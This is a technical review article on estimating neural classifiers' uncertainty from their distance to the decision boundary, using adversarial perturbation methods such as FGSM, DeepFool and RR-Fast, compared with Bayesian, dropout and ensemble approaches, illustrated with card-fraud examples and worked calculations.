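# Estimating a classifier's uncertainty by adversarial changes to its inputs, compared with Bayesian and ensemble methods

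## What it means for a classifier to be uncertain

Uncertainty estimation assigns each prediction of a machine learning model a number that indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong. For neural network classifiers, which sort images, texts or records into a fixed set of classes, most methods produce several versions of the network, run each on the same input and measure how much their answers differ. Another family of methods keeps the network fixed and instead shifts the input slightly in the direction most likely to change the predicted label. These methods then record whether the label changes, or how large a shift was needed to change it.

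An uncertainty estimate helps a user separate predictions they can act on from predictions they should check. A bank that screens card payments might automatically clear those with low uncertainty and send the rest to an analyst. This works only if the payments the classifier gets wrong are among those sent to the analyst, and much of the research tests whether they are.

### Logits, softmax confidence and the decision boundary

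Take a network that sorts card payments into two classes, fraudulent and legitimate. Its input is a list of features, numbers that describe one payment: the amount, the hour, the distance from the cardholder's home and perhaps a hundred more. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit. Suppose that for one payment the logits are 2.0 for legitimate and 0.5 for fraudulent. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

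$$p(\text{legitimate}) = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{0.5}} \approx 0.82$$

The predicted class is legitimate, and the softmax confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, is 0.82. Many papers abbreviate it as MSP, for maximum softmax probability. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, list a second measure that uses the same output, the entropy

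$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where the sum runs over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits, and for two classes it peaks at 1 bit, when each has probability 0.5. This payment has an entropy of about 0.69 bits.

The logit margin is even simpler. It is the highest logit minus the second highest, which is 1.5 here. With two classes it carries the same information as softmax confidence, since the confidence equals $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$. With three or more classes the two can rank inputs differently, because the confidence depends on every logit and the margin only on the top two. For example, logits of 2, 1 and −5 give a margin of 1 and a confidence of 0.73, while logits of 2, 0.9 and 0.9 give a higher margin of 1.1 but a lower confidence of 0.60.

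Each payment is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest-scoring classes tie, so a small step can change the predicted label. On the boundary the logit margin is zero and, in the two-class case, the confidence is 0.5. The margin is a difference between scores, not a distance to the boundary. That distance is the robust radius, the size of the smallest change to the payment that alters its label. A network whose scores rise steeply can give a large margin to a point very close to the boundary.

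Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that people often mistake a classifier's softmax output for the model's confidence. In their two-class example, the function that feeds the softmax keeps rising or falling outside the range of the training data, so a point far outside that range gets a probability of almost 1, although no training example supports it. A bank's classifier could likewise give a probability of 0.999 that a payment is legitimate, even if the payment is a thousand times larger than any the bank has seen.

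### Noise in the data and gaps in the training

Suppose a thief copies a card and spends 30 euros at the owner's usual supermarket, at the usual hour, so that every feature of the payment matches the owner's own shopping. If half of the payments with those features are fraudulent, the best possible estimate of the probability of fraud is 0.5, and another million labelled payments of the same kind wouldn't change it. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it comes from noise or class overlap in the data. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compare it to a coin flip, since even a perfect model of a fair coin has to predict heads with probability 0.5.

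Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Suppose the bank starts to accept payments from a new wallet app that is not in its training data. Fraud through the app may follow a very simple pattern, but the training data could not determine the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) needed to recognise it. Training on a few thousand labelled examples from the app would determine them and reduce the uncertainty.

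*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the usual split of predictive entropy into these two parts a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either one depending on the model and the features. If the bank began to record which device made each payment, the supermarket thief might be easy to spot, and the uncertainty previously counted as noise would then count as ignorance.

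### Several predictions from one input

An ordinary trained network has one fixed value for each weight and therefore gives one prediction per payment. That single prediction cannot reveal whether other networks, equally consistent with the training data, would have labelled the payment differently. A Bayesian neural network tackles this directly by holding a probability distribution over its weights. The modeller first chooses a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights before any data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data $D$ to give the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which favours weights that explain the data well. The prediction for a payment $x$ averages over all of them:

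$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, then repeatedly draw a set of weights from it and run the payment through the network. Variational inference, a common way to fit this distribution, stores a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters.

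MC dropout is an approximation that needs less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani left it on and ran the same input through the network many times, with different units missing on each pass. They used the average output as the prediction and the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They also proved that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a related probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process, which is the basis for calling the method Bayesian. A bank that had already trained its fraud network with dropout could apply the method without retraining.

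Deep ensembles estimate uncertainty without using the posterior. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks on the full training set, each from a different random start and with the data in a different random order, and averaged their probabilities. They recommended five networks as a default. Giving each network its own random resample of the data, as is usual with ensembles of decision trees, made the results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Five networks take five times as much computation as one, both to train and to make each prediction.

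Gillis and Trappenberg report that random starts do better than a proper Bayesian approximation because the training loss has many separate valleys. Networks from different starts settle in different valleys and so represent different solutions, whereas MC dropout and the common variational methods explore the area around just one. The survey treats deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, although calibrating the individual members narrows their lead. This ranking is not universal. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, compared all three methods on genetic data and found that Bayesian networks responded most consistently to class imbalance and unfamiliar inputs. MC dropout matched them on DNA and RNA sequences but was uncertain about every cell in a cell-typing task.

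Whichever method supplies the predictions, something has to boil their disagreement down to one number. The standard choice is the mutual information score. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced it as a way to pick the inputs on which plausible settings of the parameters disagree most, so that a labeller's time goes where a label would teach the model something. With $T$ predictions $p_1, \dots, p_T$ for one input, the estimate is

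$$I = H\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]$$

that is, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions.

If two predictors both give the supermarket payment a fraud probability of 0.5, their average is also 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If one predictor gives the payment from the new wallet app a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it 0.99, the average is again 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction alone has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so the score is about 0.92. The averaged prediction alone doesn't distinguish the two payments. As *BatchBALD* (2019) explains, the score can be high only when the entropy of the average is high and the average entropy of the individual predictions is low, which requires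 confident predictions that contradict each other. For this reason, Smith and Gal treat the score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The formula cannot detect mistakes that all versions of a network share. For example, if both predictors assign a probability of 0.99 to the same wrong class, they agree, and the score is zero.

Running a payment through a network five or fifty times is also too slow for some uses. Two methods that need only a single pass are often compared with input-based scores. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduces DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which converts the input into a vector of learned features and uses the distance to the nearest class centre as the uncertainty. A training penalty keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input, so unfamiliar inputs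 are less likely to fall near a centre by accident. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduces DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), which puts a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, on top of the learned features. Constraints on the network roughly preserve distances between inputs. On a small image benchmark, the whole model ran only 3% slower than an ordinary softmax network.

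### Small changes to the input

The input-based methods borrow their machinery from research on attacks. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone has chosen, with the help of the model's gradients or outputs, so as to change the prediction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very cheap recipe for one, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

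$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $y$ is the label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each feature of the input, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every feature moves by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss. Computing this change takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

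A simple linear version of the fraud classifier shows why this works so well. Let the logit margin in favour of "legitimate" be a weighted sum of 100 features plus a constant, with each weight equal to 0.05 or −0.05. An FGSM step of size $\varepsilon$ shifts each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin, so the margin falls by $100 \times 0.05 \times \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$. The payment from before, with its margin of 1.5, reaches the decision boundary at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the margin by only about 0.15. This gap grows with the number of features, which is very large for images.

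Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that a photo-recognition network gave an example image by altering each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. They also tested a network on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a much larger step of 0.25. It mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, so its softmax confidence was a poor guide to whether its labels for those images were correct.

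For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the worst possible change of a given size. For a deep network it only approximates that change, which Goodfellow and colleagues justified by arguing that such networks are almost linear around a given input. That assumption has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that inputs and their FGSM versions generally lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM still produces adversarial examples, but if one FGSM step doesn't change a deep network's label, a better-chosen step of the same size might.

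The FGSM formula needs a label. When FGSM is used to estimate uncertainty, the true label is unknown at prediction time, so the user has to use the predicted label or an arbitrary one.

Bayesian networks, MC dropout and deep ensembles vary a classifier's weights and hold the input fixed, whereas input-based methods vary the input to a classifier with fixed weights. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2021) draw this contrast in *Adversarial Attack for Uncertainty Estimation*, where they present their own method, Monte Carlo adversarial attack (MC-AA). MC-AA moves copies of an input back and forth along the FGSM direction and scores uncertainty by how much the predictions on those copies disagree. If we picture payments as points, changing the weights moves the boundary, and perturbing the input moves the payment. Either change can put a payment that lies close to the boundary on the other side.

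Far from the decision boundary, methods that change the input and methods that vary the weights can give different answers. Suppose the payment from the new wallet app lies deep inside the region that the network labels legitimate. Five networks trained from different starting weights may well disagree about it, because the training data didn't determine its label. But a single fixed network will still label the payment legitimate after any small change to it. Weight-based methods also miss some uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich gave networks a measure of the noise in each input alongside the input itself. On a toy problem with two classes, increasing that noise clearly changed the uncertainty estimates of ensembles and one variational method, but barely changed those of MC dropout or DUQ.

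### How researchers grade an uncertainty score

Datasets do not record the true uncertainty of each input, so researchers judge an uncertainty score by how useful it is. The most common test is misclassification detection. Researchers run the classifier on test inputs with known labels and use the score, which is computed without those labels, to rank the predictions from least to most uncertain. They then check whether the wrong predictions are among those ranked most uncertain.

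Suppose the fraud classifier labels ten payments and gets eight right. The table below ranks the payments by softmax confidence. The last column gives the error rate if the bank accepts every prediction down to that row and sends the rest to the analyst.

| Predictions kept | Confidence of the last one | Right or wrong | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0 |
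| 3 | 0.97 | right | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 0 |
| 5 | 0.93 | wrong | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.81 | right | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.74 | right | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.66 | right | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.54 | wrong | 0.200 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one. Eight correct and two wrong predictions make sixteen pairs. The mistake at 0.54 scores below all eight correct predictions, so those eight pairs are in the right order. The mistake at 0.93 scores below only four of them, which adds four more. The AUROC is therefore 12/16, or 0.75. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

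Alarab and Prakoonwit construct the same kind of curve differently. They set a threshold on the uncertainty, count wrong predictions above it as successes and correct predictions above it as false alarms, and vary the threshold across its full range. The area under this curve, the AUROC, measures how well the uncertainty score tells right predictions from wrong ones. It is easily confused with a fraud classifier's ordinary AUROC, which measures how well the classifier tells fraud from legitimate payments.

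AURC is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of predictions kept. Lower is better. For ten predictions, it can be approximated by the average of the last column, which is about 0.095. A perfect ranking, with both mistakes at the bottom, would give 0.031, and a random ranking would give 0.2 on average, which is the classifier's overall error rate.

AURC improves when the classifier is more accurate, as well as when its uncertainty score is better. A classifier that makes one mistake in ten and ranks its predictions at random has an average AURC of 0.1, nearly as good as the 0.095 in the example, although its uncertainty score is worthless. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it avoids this problem, but the bank cannot use it to tell how many mistakes get through. The difference matters whenever a study compares one network with an ensemble, because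 averaging several networks tends to raise accuracy as well.

Neither measure tests calibration, the match between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the payments it labels with a confidence of 0.8. Halving every confidence in the table would leave the ranking and both measures unchanged but make the probabilities badly wrong.

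Plain softmax confidence does rather well on tests of this kind, despite its faults. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It plotted accuracy on the predictions kept against the share rejected, which gives the same information as a risk–coverage curve. A single ordinary network was highly competitive, and only some of the more elaborate methods beat it. But on photographs unlike any in the training set, deep ensembles and some other methods clearly outperformed the single network.

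## Distance to the decision boundary as a measure of uncertainty

The robust radius measures how close an input lies to the decision boundary. For an input $x$ with predicted label $\hat{y}(x)$, it is

$$r(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)$$

where $\delta$ holds the change to each feature and $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the whole change. The true label does not appear in the definition, so a bank could compute the radius for a payment that nobody has checked. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, use the radius as a confidence score, on the reasoning that a network deserves less trust when a tiny change to the input would have produced another answer. They found that misclassified images usually have smaller radii than correctly classified ones.

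The distance to the decision boundary depends, sometimes a great deal, on how we measure the size of a change to the input. The L-infinity norm, which Yan and Weng use, is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

### Margin divided by slope

For a linear model with two classes, the radius has an exact formula. Write the logit margin as $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight $w_j$ per feature. A change $\delta$ shifts the margin by $w \cdot \delta$, and the payment reaches the boundary when the margin hits zero. If no feature may move by more than $r$, the fastest way down is an FGSM step of size $r$, which lowers the margin by $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights, the L1 norm $\|w\|_1$. Setting that fall equal to the margin gives

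$$r_\infty(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_1}$$

If the limit is on Euclidean length instead, the fastest way down is the straight line perpendicular to the boundary. A step of length $r$ along it lowers the margin by $r\|w\|_2$, so

$$r_2(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_2}$$

The earlier fraud classifier had 100 weights of 0.05 or −0.05, so $\|w\|_1 = 5$ and $\|w\|_2 = 0.5$. The payment with a margin of 1.5 again has an L-infinity radius of 0.3, and its Euclidean radius is 3. Both radii correspond to the same change, since changing each of the 100 features by 0.3 moves the input a Euclidean distance of $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$.

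In this model, the radius ranks payments no better than softmax confidence does. The model applies the same weights to every payment, so the formula divides every margin by the same constant and leaves the payments' order unchanged. The radius can add information only if the slope differs between inputs or there are more than two classes.

In a deep network the slope does differ. For a small change, the margin is approximately $m(x) + \nabla m(x) \cdot \delta$, where the gradient $\nabla m(x)$ takes over the role of the weights. The same argument then gives an approximate radius:

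$$r_\infty(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_1} \qquad\qquad r_2(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_2}$$

Two payments can have the same softmax confidence but lie at different distances from the decision boundary. Suppose both have a margin of 1.5, and so a confidence of 0.82. If the L1 norm of the gradient is 5 at the first payment and 50 at the second, their L-infinity radii are about 0.3 and 0.03, so the second is ten times closer to the boundary. A payment with higher confidence can also be closer to the boundary than one with lower confidence. A third payment with a margin of 4.6 has a confidence of 0.99, but if its gradient has an L1 norm of 92, its radius is only 0.05, smaller than the first payment's.

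With three or more classes, the predicted class has a separate boundary with each other class. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' logits by the slope of that gap with respect to the input, then takes the smallest estimate. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class, because the gap to a lower-scoring class may shrink faster as the input changes.

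### Estimating the radius of a deep network

Dividing the margin by the slope gives only a first estimate of the distance to the boundary in a deep network, because the slope changes between the input and the boundary. Computing the exact distance is usually infeasible. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that even checking whether any change below a given size flips the label is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a standard component. Practical methods instead search for a point where the boundary is crossed.

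DeepFool repeats the first guess until the label changes. In each round, it computes the logits and their gradients at the current point, estimates the distance to each rival class and jumps to the nearest estimated boundary. Once the label changes, it adds up the jumps and multiplies the total by 1.02 so that the final point is across the boundary and not on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that it usually needs fewer than three rounds.

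An example with one feature shows how DeepFool works and its main weakness, which is that it can overshoot the boundary. Suppose the margin is $2 - x^2$ and the payment is at $x = 1$. The margin there is 1 and falls at a rate of 2, so DeepFool moves by 0.5 to $x = 1.5$. The margin is now −0.25, so the label has changed and the algorithm stops. The boundary is actually at $x = \sqrt{2}$, a distance of 0.41, but DeepFool does not refine its estimate of 0.5.

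Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found Euclidean perturbations about five times smaller than those of FGSM on small images, and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because they used a single step size for each dataset, large enough to change the predicted class of 90% of the images, so FGSM perturbed most images more than necessary. When they measured both methods in the L-infinity norm, for which FGSM is designed, the gap shrank to a factor of two to three.

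DeepFool is also slow, since every round needs a gradient for every class. FAB, the "fast adaptive boundary" attack that Croce and Hein published in 2020, also searches for minimal perturbations. Yan and Weng point out that both methods come from work on benchmarking robustness, where accuracy matters more than speed. For a bank that wants a score for every payment, speed matters more, and the two estimators Yan and Weng propose need much less computation.

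RR-BS, their binary search, uses one backward pass to find the FGSM direction $d$ for the predicted label. It then tries a small step along $d$ and keeps doubling it until the label changes. For the linear payment with a radius of 0.3, steps of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 don't change the label but 0.32 does, so the boundary lies between 0.16 and 0.32. The midpoint, 0.24, doesn't change the label, which narrows the interval to 0.24 to 0.32, and each further test halves it again. Yan and Weng allow 25 forward passes in total. The original prediction and six doubling tests use seven of them, and the remaining 18 halvings are enough to locate this boundary to within a millionth.

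RR-Fast keeps the direction and replaces the search with a straight-line forecast. Let $h_i(t)$ be the logit of class $i$ after a step of size $t$ along $d$. The method runs the network at $t = 0$ and at $t = 0.01$ and takes the difference between the two logits, divided by 0.01, as the slope $h'_i$. If the logits carried on in straight lines, class $i$ would draw level with the predicted class when

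$$h_{\text{pred}} + t\,h'_{\text{pred}} = h_i + t\,h'_i$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t_i = \frac{h_{\text{pred}} - h_i}{h'_i - h'_{\text{pred}}}$$

The numerator is always positive. The denominator is positive only if the score of class $i$ is rising relative to that of the predicted class. Otherwise the two scores never meet in this direction, so the crossing point $t_i$ is treated as infinite. The estimated radius is the smallest $t_i$.

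Suppose a network gives an input the logits 3, 1 and 0, and after a step of 0.01 they become 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5. The slopes are −50, 50 and 150. At these rates, the runner-up's logit would equal the predicted class's at $t = (3-1)/(50+50) = 0.02$, but the third class's would do so sooner, at $t = (3-0)/(150+50) = 0.015$. At that point the predicted class and the third class both have a logit of 2.25, while the runner-up has 1.75. The estimated radius is therefore 0.015, which depends on the third class, while the logit margin compares only the top two classes.

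Yan and Weng's printed formula has the terms of its denominator, $h'_{\text{pred}} - h'_i$, in the wrong order. With that order, the two crossings are −0.02 and −0.015, and the paper's rule replaces negative values with infinity, so the method would find no boundary. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone who implements RR-Fast from the paper needs to swap the two terms.

Yan and Weng timed the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a WideResNet-28 network and two graphics processors:

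| Method | Images per second |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 952.4 |
| RR-Fast | 824.7 |
| RR-BS | 59.6 |
| FAB | 17.7 |
| RR-BS with a stronger attack (PGD) | 9.0 |
| DeepFool | 6.0 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small gradient steps instead of one large one. RR-Fast is about 47 times as fast as FAB and 137 times as fast as DeepFool. It is nearly as fast as softmax confidence, but that comparison probably favors RR-Fast. Yan and Weng count a forward and a backward pass for their softmax baseline because they first adjust the input with a gradient step. Plain softmax confidence needs only the forward pass, while RR-Fast needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

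### How wrong the estimate can be

If an attack flips the label with a change of size 0.3, the radius is at most 0.3. It may be much less, because a smaller change in a direction the attack never tried might also flip the label. A successful attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the radius. Using that bound to estimate uncertainty can make a doubtful prediction look safe, because the bound may overestimate the radius.

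A search along one line can also miss the first crossing on that line. Suppose the label flips at 0.1, flips back at 0.15 and flips again at 0.3. A search that doubles the distance from 0.01 tests 0.08 and then 0.16, where the original label has returned, and first finds a changed label at 0.32. The binary search then converges to 0.3, three times the distance to the nearest crossing. In their own line search, Brau and colleagues test repeated halvings of the starting interval and keep the shortest step that still flips the label. This makes a miss less likely but does not rule it out.

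RR-Fast predicts where an input would cross the decision boundary without running the network at that point. The real crossing may be nearer, further away or absent, so the predicted distance isn't even an upper bound on the true distance.

Brau and colleagues worked out when it is possible to say more. Their method follows the Euclidean gradient from an input in a straight line until it meets the boundary, at a distance $t$. They proved that close enough to a smooth boundary, the true distance $d$ satisfies

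$$\frac{t}{\rho} < d \le t$$

for any chosen $\rho$ between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2. Two things make this work. Near the boundary, the gradient at the input points in almost the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point, so the line sets off in roughly the right direction. And a small enough patch of a smooth boundary is almost flat, so a line that is slightly off course still hits it without a long detour. The value they favour is $\rho \approx 1.46$. If the line meets the boundary at 0.3, the true distance is then between about 0.21 and 0.3.

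How close an input must be to the decision boundary for the guarantee to hold depends on how sharply the network's gradient turns. Nobody can compute that for a real network, so Brau and colleagues estimated the distance from data. They took a random 60% of the test images and found the shortest distance at which the inequality failed. Only a small share of inputs fell within that distance: 970 of the 8,775 handwritten digits in the range they studied, and 852 of 5,424 images on CIFAR-10. Attacks still broke the bound for one of these CIFAR-10 images and for one image within the estimated distance in a set of clothing pictures. The proof also assumes an infinitely differentiable function, which a ReLU network isn't, although Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function can stand in for it.

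In the same experiments, the methods that need less computation overestimated the distance on average. Brau and colleagues compared them with the smallest perturbation found by any of three methods, including an optimiser that evaluated the network about 50,000 times per image on CIFAR-10. This reference distance averaged 0.283 for the CIFAR-10 images. The average was 0.346 with DeepFool, which is 22% too high, and 0.483 with the straight-line search, which is 71% too high. On digits, the straight-line search did slightly better than DeepFool, overestimating by 25% compared with 30%. Smaller perturbations than the reference ones may exist, so the true errors could be larger.

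CLEVER, a method from Weng and colleagues, estimates a lower bound on the distance by sampling gradients around the input to estimate how fast the margin could fall. When Brau and colleagues gave it 20 evaluations per class, about as many as their own search needs, between 32% and 67% of its lower bounds exceeded the reference distance. Dividing their own search's result by 1.46 gave a lower bound that exceeded the reference distance for at most 0.54% of the same images. But CLEVER's recommended setting is 512,000 gradient evaluations, so the test shows only that it fails with few evaluations.

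These estimation errors matter less for detecting the classifier's mistakes than for certifying its security. If every estimate were 50% too high, the ranking of inputs would be the same. Only errors that differ proportionally between inputs can change the ranking. Brau and colleagues' estimates are most accurate for inputs near the boundary, which are the ones a bank would send to its analyst. Yan and Weng also found that error detection depends little on how precisely they estimated the radius.

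### Norms, units and measurement error

A harder problem is that the radius depends on how distance is measured. For example, suppose two payments, A and B, both have a margin of 1.5. The margin at A depends equally on all 100 features, with a slope of 0.05 for each, while the margin at B depends on only one feature, with a slope of 2.

| | L-infinity radius | Euclidean radius |
|---|---|---|
| Payment A | 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 | 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 |
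| Payment B | 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 | 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 |

Payment A is more uncertain than payment B when distance is measured in the L-infinity norm, but less uncertain in the Euclidean norm. The L-infinity norm counts only the largest change to any feature, so changing every feature by the same amount counts no more than changing one. This makes predictions that rest on many small contributions look more uncertain.

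The choice of units causes the same problem. Suppose the margin depends on the amount in euros and the distance from home in kilometres. At payment C the slopes are 0.01 per euro and 0.05 per kilometre, and at payment D they are swapped. With margins of 1.5, both have an L-infinity radius of 1.5/0.06 = 25. If we record the distance in metres and adjust the network so that all its predictions stay the same, the slopes for distance become a thousand times smaller, and the radii become about 149 for C and 30 for D. D now looks five times as uncertain as C, although the payments and their softmax confidences have not changed.

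Image researchers can mostly ignore differences in scale between features, because all pixels share a scale. In a table of mixed features, researchers usually divide each feature by its standard deviation. This removes the units, but it also makes a change of one standard deviation in the amount count the same as a change of one standard deviation in the hour, and there may be no good reason for that.

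In the physical sciences a better ruler is sometimes available, because experimenters know how precise their instruments are. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, measure the size of a change from $x$ to $x'$ as

$$\eta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\frac{x_i - x'_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $\sigma_i$ is the measurement error of feature $i$. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies the change and the error by the same thousand, so $\eta$ stays put. MiniFool looks for the $x'$ that minimises $\eta$ plus the squared difference between the predicted class's new probability and a target, normally zero. If changes within the measurement error can bring that probability down, the minimum lies at an input with a different label. If only implausible changes would do it, the minimum stays near the original. The user then multiplies all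 the errors by a factor $s$ and records the value at which the label flips.

Flek and colleagues developed this method for IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole. A neural network had helped to identify seven events as likely tau neutrinos, with an expected 0.5 false positives among them. The team assumed an error of 10% in each recorded pixel value, which is roughly right for the instrument. The classification of one event changed at $s = 1$ or below, so ordinary measurement error could account for its original label. The other six changed only near $s = 10$, which would require errors of about 100%, and the experiment rules those out. In simulations, where the true label is known, the classification of misclassified events typically changed at around $s = 1$ or below, while genuine tau neutrinos needed a much larger $s$.

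This is about as interpretable as a distance to the boundary can be. It has a small weakness, because $\eta$ is an average over all features and a very large change to a handful of pixels therefore adds little to it. In the one simulated event that Flek and colleagues checked, no pixel had changed by more than 2.2 standard errors, which is not unusual among so many pixels.

A bigger limitation is that the user has to know the errors on the inputs. For particle jets from the CMS experiment at CERN, the network had more than 600 inputs of different kinds, and the team could not assign a meaningful error to each. They normalised the inputs and set all the nominal errors to a common value. The factor $s$ then works only as a relative score, which brings back the original scaling problem. A bank would have the same difficulty, since it knows the amount of a payment to the cent and has no obvious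 measurement error to assign to it. MiniFool can also take a few seconds per input, compared with about a millisecond for RR-Fast in Yan and Weng's test.

### Earlier use in active learning

Researchers used distance to the boundary as an uncertainty score in active learning before anyone tested it as a way to catch errors in deep networks. In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Researchers had long chosen the examples closest to the boundary when working with support vector machines, an older type of classifier for which the distance is easy to compute. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) applied the same method to deep networks, using DeepFool to estimate the distance.

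Their method, DFAL, trains a network on the labelled examples, draws a random pool of unlabelled ones and runs DeepFool on each. It sends the examples with the smallest perturbations to the labeller. It then adds each of these examples and its perturbed copy to the training set under the same label, and trains the network again.

Ducoffe and Precioso's algorithm selects the examples with the smallest perturbations first because they are the most uncertain. The widely cited *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) contradicts itself on this point. It states that "a higher distance indicates higher uncertainty", but a few sentences later it states that a small perturbation means an example is closer to the boundary and more uncertain. Only the later statement agrees with the algorithm.

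Ducoffe and Precioso compared DFAL with other ways of choosing examples, on handwritten digits, photographs of shoes and bags, and simple sketches. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after 1,000 labels. Core-set selection picks examples that together cover the dataset well. The mutual information column uses MC dropout with ten passes.

| Dataset and network | DFAL | Core-set | Mutual information | Softmax entropy | Random |
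|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet5 | 98.02 | 98.03 | 94.24 | 96.41 | 95.31 |
| Digits, VGG8 | 98.59 | 97.88 | 94.32 | 94.60 | 94.46 |
| Shoes and bags, LeNet5 | 99.10 | 99.25 | 97.95 | 98.98 | 98.07 |
| Shoes and bags, VGG8 | 99.50 | 99.12 | 97.83 | 83.75 | 97.08 |
| Sketches, LeNet5 | 91.09 | 90.53 | 88.45 | 89.09 | 89.42 |
| Sketches, VGG8 | 93.91 | 92.62 | 92.87 | 91.03 | 89.94 |

DFAL beats the mutual information score and softmax entropy in every row, and it matches or beats core-set selection in most. It was also faster, taking 127 seconds to pick ten digits from a pool of 800, while core-set selection took at least 785 seconds.

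However, the table is weak evidence that distance is the better uncertainty score. DFAL trains on two images per label, the original and a perturbed copy, while mutual information, entropy and core-set selection train on one. To match the accuracy of LeNet5 trained on all the digits, DFAL needed 1,210 labels but 2,410 training images, while core-set selection needed 1,810 of each. Some of DFAL's lead may therefore come from the extra images rather than its choice of examples. The mutual information score did worse than random selection in four of the six rows, which Ducoffe and Precioso attribute to picking many similar examples at once. The entropy result is 83.75% at 100, 500, 800 and 1,000 labels, so something probably went wrong in that training. The claim that DFAL always beats random selection isn't quite right, because with 100 labels on shoes and bags, LeNet5 reached 94.62% with DFAL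 and 95.50% with random selection.

The examples DFAL picked were often useful for training other networks. VGG8 reached 97.80% accuracy when trained on digits chosen with LeNet5, against 94.46% with random digits. The exception was that LeNet5 did slightly worse when trained on sketches chosen with VGG8 than on random sketches. This suggests that different networks' boundaries often lie near the same examples, but not reliably enough to treat the radius as a property of the input alone.

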